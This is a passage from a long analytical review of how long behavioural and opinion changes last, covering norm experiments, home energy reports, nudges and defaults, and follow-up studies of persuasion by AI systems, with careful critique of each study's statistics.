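Students at a school see each other every day and care what the others think. In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow tried to change what students saw as normal behaviour in a conflict. Their experiment covered 24,191 students at 56 New Jersey middle schools in the 2012–13 school year.

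The researchers first mapped who spent time with whom at every school. They then randomly selected schools for the programme and, in each one, randomly chose 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict. *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, a paper about a later adaptation, describes how these students listed the kinds of conflict they saw at their own school, wrote slogans about them and turned the slogans into posters. Paluck told CNN (2016) that the message had to come from students because students learn their school's norms "by observing what other students think and do".

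The paper reported 30 percent fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than in the comparison schools, a figure that is still cited. In *Correction*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018) reduced it to 25 percent, because they had divided a rounded effect of 0.06, adjusted for differences between the schools, by an unadjusted average of 0.20. They also reported that the overall effect is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The study covered 24,000 people, but the researchers assigned whole schools to the programme, so this comparison had only 56 units. Schools also differ a great deal in how many conflicts they report, which makes an effect harder to detect.

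The effect was stronger where the chosen group included more "social referents", students who attract a lot of attention from others. *Changing climates of conflict* also reports that these students spread the perception that conflict was less normal. The number of social referents in each group varied by chance, so it is unlikely that the schools with more of them in the group were calmer to begin with. The stronger effect of social referents also suggests that the size of a minority matters less in a school than in Centola's game, where random pairing gave everyone the same audience.

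The programme and the measurements both took place within a single school year. The experiment therefore measured the norm only while students were still seeing the same classmates and posters. It did not test whether the norm lasted after the summer, when the oldest students had left and a new year group had arrived.

### What keeps a norm going

Each of these experiments shows part of the same process. People repeatedly see what others do and come to expect it. They approve of those who conform and disapprove of those who don't, and newcomers learn the behaviour from existing members. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) reviews research on norms from psychology, economics, anthropology and several other fields. That research supports much of this account but also complicates it.

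People can apparently come to feel that they should do something just by seeing others do it, without anyone arguing for it. By the age of four, children treat what a group usually does as what its members should do, and they object when someone does otherwise. Adults make a similar inference, which some researchers call the "common is moral" heuristic. Observation can also weaken a norm, since people who see others break it may start to break it themselves.

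Correcting mistaken expectations sometimes has a lasting effect. Gelfand and colleagues cite an experiment in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn and colleagues. Most young married men there supported women working outside the home, but they greatly underestimated how many other men did, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. After the researchers told men the true figure, women's participation in the labour force was higher months later. This is probably the best reason to think that a brief intervention can change behaviour through a norm. But the men learned something true about people they lived among, so later conversations with neighbours could confirm it. Those conversations would have undermined a false message.

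Gelfand and colleagues describe punishment as crucial to the stability of norms, which is hard to reconcile with the 28 days of cooperation in Spain. One answer is that people rarely punish each other in the way laboratory games allow. When Fehr and Williams let participants choose between groups with different rules, almost nobody chose the one where individuals punished each other without coordination. They preferred to agree on a standard first or to elect someone to enforce it. In daily life, people tend to confront offenders they have power over, and to gossip when they fear retaliation. Looks like the ones Lena gets for using a paper cup are a more typical sanction than a fine, and may be enough to keep a norm stable.

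The review also supports the idea that newcomers affect whether a norm lasts. In two online communities for reviewing beer, most users adopted the community's vocabulary soon after joining and then stopped changing. When the word "smell" replaced "aroma", long-standing members mostly kept to the language they had learned. A norm therefore depends on new members to continue, but they are also the main threat to it. Teaching new members helps sustain norms. In one mathematical model that Gelfand and colleagues discuss, persistent teaching can establish norms that require some sacrifice from the individual but benefit the group, such as sharing food.

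People can also internalise a norm, so that following it becomes an end in itself. They then find it painful to break, even if nobody is watching and they would gain by it. They also tend to criticise others who break it, which makes the norm look stronger to everyone else. Omar, who would refuse a paper cup in any office, has internalised the norm against using them. A few people like him could sustain a norm in a group while everyone else's expectations wavered.

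Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion that lasting traditions must be useful also looks too strong. Migrants within India often kept eating the foods of their home state even where those foods were expensive, and the worst affected consumed 7 percent fewer calories than they would have if they had adopted local tastes. A family that cooks the same dishes every day reinforces the norm far more often than a laboratory group that meets once.

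The review is cautious about sudden change and calls the mechanisms behind tipping points a "black box". The adoption of any innovation tends to start slowly, speed up and then slow again, and the fast phase can look like a tipping point even if no threshold exists. Centola and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the size of the minority directly. But their players had no group identity at stake, and other experiments have found that change can stall when people feel that a new norm threatens their group. Deliberate attempts at change can also provoke a backlash. In India, people in villages that received a female leader through a quota at first reported less favourable views of women in politics, although a second round of elections under the quota raised the ambitions of girls and their parents.

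### One group member labelled as AI

A norm may last within a group without affecting how members behave elsewhere. Gelfand and colleagues mention a study of Iraqi football teams that mixed Christians and Muslims. Players treated each other better in football, but their behaviour did not change in other settings. This matters for AI systems because people usually use an agent in only one small part of their lives.

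Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, looked for such carryover in groups of three people and one bot. They told about half of their 236 participants that the fourth player was an AI and the rest that it was human. The bot followed one of three fixed strategies, contributing everything, contributing nothing or matching the group's previous average.

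The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The software multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each contributed token produced 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 0.375 to the contributor. After each round, players saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

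People then played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The researchers told participants their partner was another member of the group, though the software supplied the partner's choice. They treated cooperation in this game as a sign that the group's norm had persisted.

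Contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as is typical in this game whoever the players are. Participants with an "AI" in their group contributed only 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that the AI label would weaken cooperation. They found no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, where people who had contributed more earlier were more likely to cooperate, to nearly the same degree under both labels.

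The interval for contributions rules out a large effect of the label, but it may be somewhat too narrow. The main statistical model allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though the three people in each group watched the same total change and so influenced one another. Nearly a fifth of the participants also doubted what they had been told about the group. Excluding them did not change the conclusion, but it made the estimate less precise.

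The evidence for carryover is weaker. The whole study took 17 minutes on average, and participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma straight after the group game, with a supposed member of the same group. Any norm therefore had to last only minutes and carry over only to someone supposedly from that group. Generous people would also tend to contribute in the group game and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if no norm had formed, so the link between the two does not show that the group changed anyone's behaviour.

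Whether the bot gave everything or nothing had no clear effect on contributions. The bot made up a quarter of the group, about the share at which Centola's confederates began to change the group's norm, but participants saw only a total that combined its contribution with those of two other people. This limits what the experiment can show about AI agents that set an example, as the ones in the donation chat did. Mutzner and colleagues state that their result holds when individual choices are hidden, and suggest showing each member's contribution in future studies.

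They also note that the people in their groups always outnumbered the bot. In an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), participants who believed all their partners were machines cooperated less than people with human partners. Punishment alone did not close the gap, but a combination of rewards and punishment from the other players did.

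## Home energy reports and other nudges after they stop

In the group experiments, people learned what others did by watching or hearing them. Home energy reports give people similar information by letter, and electricity meters have recorded how much households use after the letters stop. Each report compares a household's electricity use with that of about 100 neighbours in similar homes and gives tips for using less. The reports are a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers behaviour without removing options or changing prices much. By 2014 the company Opower was producing them for 6.2 million households in the United States on behalf of their electricity suppliers.

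Home energy reports are well suited to studying persistence because meters keep recording households' energy use after the last report arrives. Meters also record what people do rather than what they say, so demand effects are less of a concern than with a questionnaire.

### Stopping the letters at random

Allcott and Rogers followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. Households were randomly assigned either to get letters, mostly monthly or quarterly, or to a control group. After about two years, the letters stopped for about a third of the recipients, 36,000 households chosen at random, and continued for the other 71,000.

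The second draw lets researchers compare the households whose letters stopped with the control group, to measure how much of the saving remained, and with the households that still got letters, to measure what further letters added.

| Saving compared with the control group (kilowatt-hours a day) | Upper Midwest | Northwest | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of letters | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
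| Second year, until some letters stopped | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Afterwards, if letters stopped | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Afterwards, if letters continued | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

The average household used about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, so a saving of 0.6 kilowatt-hours is about 2 percent. That is the same as switching off an old 60-watt light bulb for ten hours a day.

The two rows for the later period are averages over the 27 to 33 months after some households stopped getting letters. Those households retained 69, 92 and 75 percent of their second-year saving at the three sites. Their saving shrank by between 0.09 and 0.18 kilowatt-hours a day each year, which is the decay of 10 to 20 percent a year mentioned earlier. Allcott and Rogers adjusted this estimate for the weather, because households save more in very cold or hot months and a run of mild ones could look like decay. They calculate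 that if the saving kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach zero five to ten years after the last letter, but nobody had measured it for that long.

Households saved more electricity in the months after their home energy reports stopped than in the roughly two years they received them. At the site in the Northwest, for example, the average household saved 405 kilowatt-hours during the programme and 600 afterwards. Electricity suppliers had usually assumed that the savings would end when the reports did, so they failed to count more than half of the total.

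Even so, continuing the letters increased the later saving by 50 to 60 percent. At the two sites where letters kept arriving at the same rate, the saving was still growing in the fourth year. The site in the Upper Midwest cut back to two letters a year, and its saving began to shrink slightly.

### A saving that jumps and slips back

The site in the Northwest had meters that recorded electricity use every day, which let Allcott and Rogers see how the saving built up. Households responded to each of the first four letters within days, cutting their use by about another 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day. The cut was largest about ten days after a letter arrived, and then use began to rise again. Among households that received quarterly letters, it rose fast enough that the whole cut would have disappeared in just over three months, but the next letter always arrived before then.

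When the fifth letter arrived, these households were saving 0.35 kilowatt-hours a day. They would have been saving 0.79 if they had kept up all four cuts. They therefore lost more than half of each new saving, but the rest accumulated.

After the fourth letter, households reacted to each new one only about a fifth as strongly as before, but their total saving was larger and kept growing. In a sense they had habituated, because the letters no longer surprised them. Researchers who looked only at the days around each letter would have concluded that the programme had almost stopped working, when it was in fact saving the most energy.

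Savings therefore lasted longer after repeated letters. In absolute terms, they declined four to eight times faster between the early letters than after the letters stopped at two years. But no households in the trial received only one letter, so the long-run effect of one letter is an extrapolation from the weeks before the next one arrived. From this, Allcott and Rogers estimate that a one-letter programme would cost 4.3 cents for each kilowatt-hour saved, and that extending it to two years would save more electricity at 1.0 to 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. They suggest testing long-run effects directly by stopping an intervention at many different points for different people. The same design would suit any intervention that researchers have tested in only one session.

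### Why some effects outlast the intervention

Frey and Rogers use the energy letters to illustrate their four routes to persistence. Someone who repeatedly switches off the lights on leaving a room may form a habit and start to do it without thinking. A letter may also change what people believe, such as how wasteful they think their home is compared with others. It may prompt them to buy something that makes saving energy easier from then on, such as an efficient washing machine. After the letters stop, something else may encourage them to keep saving, such as a lower bill or a neighbour who takes an interest.

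These routes differ in how much they still require of people. A habit lasts only while the situation that triggers it stays much the same. A belief affects behaviour only if it comes to mind at the right moment. An efficient washing machine keeps saving electricity even if its owner has forgotten why they chose it. The office workers at the café could similarly each buy a good mug and keep it next to the till.

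Besides habituation, effects can fade because people stop thinking about a message before the next one comes. If the nudge is part of the surroundings, such as a form with one option already ticked, taking it away removes the cue altogether.

Households seem to have backslid between early letters mostly because their attention faded. If they had learned something useful about electricity, they would have had no reason to abandon it within two weeks, and few people forget such facts so quickly. Allcott and Rogers think it less likely that households tried the tips and decided they weren't worth the trouble, because surveys suggest that people put more effort into things they were already doing instead of trying new ones. Households also started to slip before a new electricity bill could show them how much they had saved.

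The slower decline after two years is harder to explain. To find out whether people had bought equipment, Allcott and Rogers checked which households had claimed rebates or loans from their electricity supplier for things such as efficient appliances and insulation. In the Southwest, 48 per 1,000 households that got letters had claimed one, compared with 44 per 1,000 in the control group. That difference accounted for less than 2 percent of the saving. They concluded that the rest came from habits, smaller purchases that the records missed, or both.

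### What stays in the home when people move

Newer evidence suggests that the smaller purchases mattered a great deal. In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) studied 139,908 homes whose residents moved out during one of 38 trials of the letters, run between 2008 and 2013. The letters stopped when the residents moved, and the new residents had never received them. The old residents took their habits and beliefs with them but probably left behind anything they had installed.

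Before the residents moved out, homes that got the letters used 2.1 percent less electricity than the control group. After new residents moved in, those homes still used 1.1 percent less. Brandon and colleagues therefore attribute 52 percent of the saving to equipment, such as efficient light bulbs and draught-proofing for doors and windows, and 48 percent to habits. The 95 percent confidence interval for the equipment share is wide, from about 26 to 78 percent.

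This calculation assumes that the letters did not affect who moved out, that they did not affect what kind of people moved in, and that the equipment stayed in the home. The first assumption looks safe, because people in the two groups moved at almost the same rate and had used similar amounts of electricity before the trials. If some people took their new light bulbs with them, the true share for equipment would be higher than 52 percent. If the improvements attracted buyers who already used little electricity, the share would be lower. Brandon and colleagues think that buyers would hardly notice such small changes, but they had no data on how much electricity the new residents had used in their previous homes.

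Differences between types of home support the explanation. Draught-proofing saves much more electricity in a home with electric heating than in one with gas, and the saving that remained after a move was larger in electrically heated homes. Tenants saved about as much as owners while they lived in a home but left no detectable saving behind, as expected, since they have less reason and less freedom to improve a property. Homes that had received three letters or fewer showed almost no saving after the move, so a few letters may not have been enough to make people buy anything.

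Brandon and colleagues say that their result conflicts with the figure of less than 2 percent from the rebate records. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because few people would fill in a form to claim a rebate on a draught excluder. Allcott and Rogers had said that their records would miss such small purchases.

The share attributed to habits probably also includes what people did only because the latest letter had reminded them, since Brandon and colleagues measured the saving before the move while letters were still arriving. They report that, on average, 65 percent of the effect of nudges to save energy or water remains a year after they stop. If equipment accounts for about 52 of those 65 points, habits and beliefs account for only about 13. This is a rough guide because the figures come from different groups of households, but it suggests that lasting purchases kept much of the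 saving going.

Households paid for the energy-saving equipment themselves, and earlier evaluations left out this cost. Brandon and colleagues estimate that including it would reduce the net benefits of the letters by 14 to 56 percent, depending on how much the equipment cost.

### Behaviour without equipment

Charitable giving has no equivalent to installing equipment, except setting up a regular payment. Brandon and colleagues also collected studies that used comparisons with other people to encourage giving, saving money, voting or following rules. A year after the nudges stopped, an average of 4 percent of the effect remained, compared with the 65 percent for energy and water.

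Brandon and colleagues think the availability of equipment explains this gap. It may well be part of the reason, but the studies also differ in other ways, and some did not last a year. For those, they fitted an exponential curve to the shorter results and used it to estimate the effect at one year. The 4 percent therefore depends partly on that curve, which can miss a small effect that hardly fades. Still, the figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a conversation about charity will keep people giving. Brandon and colleagues suggest combining such nudges with an offer to set up future donations by default. Donations could then continue without a new decision each time, much as a more efficient washing machine keeps saving energy.

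Evidence on other household behaviour is thin. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) combined 83 studies of attempts to make people use less energy or water, drive less, waste less food or recycle more. While the interventions were running, they improved behaviour by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), which is a very small effect. In studies with at least 500 people in each group, the average was 0.03.

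Only 15 of the 83 studies that Nisa and colleagues reviewed measured behaviour after the intervention ended, half of them within about six and a half weeks. The average effect in those 15 studies was 0.13, slightly larger than the average during the interventions. The confidence interval ran from a benefit of 0.42 to a harm of 0.28, so the data are compatible with a lasting effect, no effect or a reversal. Nisa and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting benefit, but people often cite the paper for the stronger claim that such effects disappear.

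Half of the interventions in the full collection also lasted a week or less. A week leaves little time to form a habit or replace an appliance, so their results could not contradict those of a trial that sent letters for two years. Nisa and colleagues found that longer interventions were no more effective than short ones while they were running, but did not report whether longer ones had larger effects after they ended.

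### A default option, one day later

A default is the option that takes effect unless a person chooses something else. It is probably the purest example of a nudge that works by changing people's surroundings, since they can follow it without forming an opinion. In *The Effects of Nudges*, Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse (2021) tested whether people would repeat a default choice the next day, when no option was preselected.

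In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, participants chose between a 7-minute and a 12-minute questionnaire for the same pay. On the first day, the researchers preselected the longer one for half of them. In a third experiment, people made ten imaginary purchases in an online supermarket. For half of the participants, the researchers preselected a healthier product and displayed it larger.

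| Share choosing the preselected option (default group / control group) | Day 1, with the default | Day 2, without it | Difference on day 1 and day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire, first experiment | 57.2% / 50.9% | 51.4% / 45.6% | 6.3 and 5.8 points |
| Longer questionnaire, second experiment | 64.3% / 55.5% | 62.5% / 53.2% | 8.8 and 9.3 points |
| Healthier food | 29.4% / 22.7% | 25.5% / 23.5% | 6.7 and 2.0 points |

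Almost all of the effect on questionnaire choice lasted until the second day, but most of the effect on food did not. The second experiment is better evidence than the first because only its second-day result was clearly significant. In the first, the researchers also recruited several hundred more people after an initial sample gave an unclear result, which makes a false positive more likely.

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suggest that people who accepted the default inferred from their own behaviour that they didn't mind long questionnaires. Those who chose the longer version had a better opinion of it, and their opinions helped predict what they chose the next day. But the group given the default did not, on average, have a better opinion of long questionnaires than the control group. People who already liked long questionnaires may have chosen them on both days, so the data don't show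 that the default changed anyone's attitude. Participants may just have repeated their choice from the day before, and a single day is too short to show how long they would continue.

### Desks raised overnight

*Defaults at Work* (Celis, Dirix and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 149 employees of a Belgian government organisation. Their desks could be raised for working while standing, but hardly anyone used them that way. The lead researcher changed the default in some departments by raising the desks to standing height each evening after nine o'clock, when the building was empty, so that employees found them raised in the morning. Ceiling cameras recorded every half hour how many people were standing.

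For the first week, nobody told employees why the desks had been raised. Some suspected a protest by the cleaners or a stunt by the marketing department, and three formal complaints of bullying followed. The researchers later explained the purpose by email and put signs on the desks with a request to leave them raised. Some departments also got a coaching session, in which people planned when and with whom they would stand.

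| Share of people at their desks who were standing | Before | During | One week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised desks, no explanation | 1.82% | 4.93% | 3.27% |
| Raised desks, explained | 1.81% | 11.25% | 5.51% |
| Raised desks, explained, with coaching | 1.84% | 18.80% | 10.66% |

Coaching without raised desks had no clear effect. A week after the researchers stopped raising the desks, all three nudged groups still stood more often than they had at the start. Celis and colleagues report declines of 51 percent for the explained nudge and 43 percent for the combination with coaching, but these figures don't account for the control group. Compared with that group, the explained nudge kept 38 percent of its effect and the combination kept 51 percent.

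For the unexplained nudge, the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant. The size of that difference is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.08 percentage points but its other averages imply about 1.4.

The researchers see partial habit formation in these results, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Employees took any free desk in the morning, so a person who left a desk high in the evening set the default for whoever used it next. Some of the effect may therefore have lasted because desks were already raised. The cameras did not identify individuals, so they could not show whether the same people continued to stand.

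As in the New Jersey schools, the researchers assigned whole groups instead of individuals. There were only eight departments, so each condition in the later phase had about two, and a few enthusiasts in one department could have changed the result. Everyone who got the explained nudge had already spent a week with the unexplained one. The union and management had approved only eight weeks of filming, which ruled out a longer follow-up.

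An earlier study by Venema and colleagues followed workers for longer. Celis and colleagues report that standing rose from 1.8 to 13.1 percent while the desks were raised, and was still at 10.0 percent two weeks later and 7.8 percent after two months. Those workers could also see the researchers and knew they were being watched.

Celis and colleagues think raised desks worked partly by making standing look normal, since few people want to be the only one standing in an open-plan office. They did not ask employees what they expected of each other, so this is a guess. If it is right, some people may have kept standing because their colleagues did.

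### A model of fading and learning

Cordes and Henkel (2025), in *Enhanced "Green Nudging"*, built a mathematical model of this idea. They assume that a nudge can make people act in an environmentally friendly way without making them want to, and that such behaviour fades unless people also come to prefer it. Let G be the share of people who behave in the green way, and p the share who prefer to. After one step of time, the share who behave that way is

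G′ = G − μ × G × (G − p)

where μ sets the speed of fading. Suppose that a nudge has got 80 percent of people to choose green products, but only 10 percent prefer them, and that μ is 0.2. The next value is

G′ = 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.688

So the share falls from 80 to about 69 percent, then to 61 percent at the next step. It keeps falling, more slowly each time, toward 10 percent, where only people who want the green product still choose it.

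In the model, people can also learn preferences from others. At each step, a person observes three role models. Two are peers drawn at random, and the third is a committed advocate, such as a scientist on television, who always prefers the green option. If the advocate has a weight of 0.1 in people's decisions and the peers share the rest, the share who prefer the green option after one step is

p′ = p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19

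This nearly doubles the share with a green preference, from 10 to 19 percent. If both processes continue, green behaviour falls to about 53 percent after seven steps. By then, more people prefer the green option than choose it, and green behaviour starts to rise again. It eventually reaches 100 percent, long after the nudge has ended.

That result assumes that people who come to prefer the green option never lose that preference. Cordes and Henkel also tried a version in which a fifth of them lose it at each step, because the conventional product is cheaper or more pleasant. Green behaviour then settles at about 35 percent. They treat defaults separately, since people may come to like an option they already have. Here too, a default has a lasting effect only if people come to prefer the green option faster than they return to preferring the conventional one.

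The model shows which conditions would be enough for a nudged behaviour to last, but it is not evidence that people meet them. It makes it especially easy for conformity to spread the green preference, because one of the three role models is always green and a single green peer is then enough to make a majority. Conformity should at first favour the conventional behaviour, since that is what most people do, but in the model it can spread the green preference even when nine in ten people do not share it.

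Cordes and Henkel cite the energy letters as a nudge whose effect faded relatively quickly because people had not learned to prefer saving energy. That fairly describes the weeks between the first few letters, but not the years after the last one. Their model also leaves out equipment, so it would predict that people who had replaced all their light bulbs would use as much electricity as before once they lost interest in saving it.

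## Opinions followed for up to ten months after an AI conversation

Home energy reports can prompt people to install efficient light bulbs, which keep saving energy afterwards. An argument about taxes leads to no comparable physical change, so its effect lasts only as long as people keep thinking differently. Several teams have contacted people again after a conversation with an AI system to see whether their opinions stayed changed.

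The longest of these follow-ups comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026 and contacted the same people again in September 2026.

### Debating champions against AI

Three of the four experiments measured opinions. People rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control, a chat with an OpenAI model about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes.

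The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

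The AI systems outperformed the debaters mostly by writing more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

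Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human one. Some psychologists hold that opinions last longer when people have weighed the arguments themselves, and a rapid stream of claims leaves little time for that.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, 2,782 people rated their original topics again. That was about 69 percent of those who took part in the three experiments on opinions.

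| Effect on agreement (points) | End of conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, compared with control | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans, compared with control | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI, compared with humans | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

Most of the change in opinion had faded. The AI systems' effect had fallen to 14 percent of its initial size but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5 percent and was no longer detectable.

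These figures don't show that AI changes minds more durably than people do. If the human persuaders had also retained 14 percent of their initial effect, 1.0 point would have remained, which is well inside their confidence interval. The AI's lead would then have been 0.8 points, which also fits the data. The AI's remaining effect may have been larger simply because its initial effect was larger. The results give no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

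An average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small, and it doesn't show how much each person moved. Everyone may have moved by about two points, or one person in 25 may have moved by nearly 50 and the rest not at all.

The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five for the third, so the 14 percent is an average over different delays. The researchers had published their plans for the original experiments in advance, but not for the follow-up. People who had talked with AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked with humans, and the AI's lead remained after correcting for dropout.

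### A second pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, to explain concretely what a gift would achieve, and compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a chat of about ten minutes, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

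About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and made a new decision. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead was now 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

The upper end of that interval is only 34 percent of the original lead, so the AI almost certainly kept less than half of its advantage. If the lead decayed exponentially, its half-life was under three months.

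The interval also allows for the possibility that the AI's lead vanished, or that the canvassers' donors became slightly more generous than the AI's. If the lead had shrunk to 14 percent of its original size, as the AI's effect on opinions did, it would have been 2.1 pence, which is close to the middle of the interval. The experiment therefore cannot show that the effect on giving faded faster than the effect on opinions. Both may have faded at about the same rate, with only the larger study able to detect what was left.

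The interval also covers only the difference between the AI and the canvassers. If both had made people permanently five pence more generous, that difference would have been zero. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for lasting effects of each and detected none, but the control group started with only 341 people, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

As mentioned earlier, Susan Athey thinks a first donation starts a relationship with a charity. The share of partners persuaded to give something was 6 percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers, so on her view more of the AI's partners should have given again. There is no sign that they did. But if each extra donor had given 50 pence the second time, the average would have risen by only 3 pence, which is within the interval.

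### Conspiracy theories after two months

The best-known earlier follow-up had more encouraging results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against it over three rounds of conversation, using evidence chosen to address their particular reasons for believing it. A control group talked with the AI about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the original article, as quoted by Nieman Lab, reported that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

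The journal *Science* later issued a warning about the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently and that others had trouble reproducing some of the published values. The researchers told Retraction Watch that a new analysis supported their findings (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

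In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The revised abstract covers 2,044 people and still reports the reduction of about 20 percent. It says the effect "remained 2 months later" but drops the word "undiminished". The follow-ups, at ten days and two months, cover only the first of the two experiments, which had 748 people after screening.

If the effect did hold up that well, it outlasted most effects on political opinions, possibly because the AI was disputing facts. A person who has learned why a piece of evidence is wrong may never hear the correction disputed. Opinions on policy also depend on values and party loyalty, and the news keeps reminding people of both.

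### A month after talking about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier project that Hackenburg co-led, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The figures of 36 and 42 percent retention after one month come from the first of its three experiments and refer to two separate chats with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Both remaining effects were clearly distinguishable from zero.

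The evidence from a US presidential election is weaker than usually reported. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk for about eight minutes with an AI system that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. When the researchers contacted them again over a month later, slightly more than a third of the effect on candidate preference remained.

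That figure comes from changes in individual people's preferences rather than a comparison of the two groups. For each person, the researchers calculated the change during the conversation and the change from the start to the follow-up. They estimated that for each point of immediate change, 0.34 points remained at the follow-up. They chose this method because a small remaining effect is hard to detect by comparing groups. In simulations, they detected persistence in 85 percent of the scenarios they tried with this method, and in 41 percent with a group comparison.

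The simulations added random error only to the rating at the follow-up, but real ratings before and right after a conversation contain it too. Someone whose true position is 50 might click on 46 at first and on 50 both later times. The method would treat those four points as persuasion that had lasted completely, even if the conversation had done nothing. The researchers adjusted for people's first rating, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose that a share r of the variation in ratings reflects people's stable views, and the rest is new random error each time. If the conversation has no effect on anyone, the method still gives

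b = r / (1 + r)

When r is 0.9, b is 0.47. In a real experiment, the estimate combines this error with true persistence, and nobody can tell from the estimate alone how much comes from each.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. Lin and colleagues also did this and found that 26 percent of the effect remained, but this remainder was not significantly different from zero. They also repeated their preferred analysis assuming that the 16 percent of people who did not return had lost all of their change, and got 25 percent. A quarter is therefore a better summary than a third, but it is uncertain.

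At the follow-up, people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI (interval 0.4 to 5.5). There was no such difference in the share who said they would vote for Trump.

### Two weeks without visible decay

Effects on intellectual humility and moral judgement did not visibly fade within two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, an AI system taught people what it means to accept that they might be wrong. It asked them to apply the idea to various situations and then to think of situations of their own. On a seven-point questionnaire, their scores rose by 0.187 points more than those of a control group, and the difference was the same 14 days later.

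This result is compatible with losing about 60 percent of an effect in a month, although the two look very different. At the rate of decay in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 33 and 38 percent of an effect would be gone after 14 days, and the humility experiment could not rule out a loss of almost half. A two-week study of 400 people is too short and too small to distinguish a permanent change from one that will mostly disappear within months.

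*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that an effect grew over two weeks, but the apparent growth came from a general drift in ratings. The study followed 47 students and other young adults in Hong Kong who had rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative. When a chatbot argued for leniency, their ratings fell by 0.50 points on a nine-point scale, and after two weeks they were 0.67 points below where they had started. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms also fell, by 0.03 points at first and 0.20 points after two weeks, so the difference was 0.47 points both times. The stricter comparison described earlier, with acts that people had also initially rated above 5, shows some loss of the effect.

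The same people also rated how severely the offenders should be punished. The chatbot shifted those ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect was gone after two weeks. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue about immorality, not punishment, so the change may have lasted only on the question people had discussed.

They suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because earlier research found that people stop conforming to others' opinions within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuaders. The experiments with debaters and canvassers compared AI and human persuaders directly and could not establish a difference in the share of the effect that lasted.

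### Kidneys for sale, 18 weeks on

Most of these studies contacted people again only once. Sheen (2025) did so three times for *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. In the first of two experiments, 632 Americans gave their opinion on whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Most of them then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which argued in favour. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

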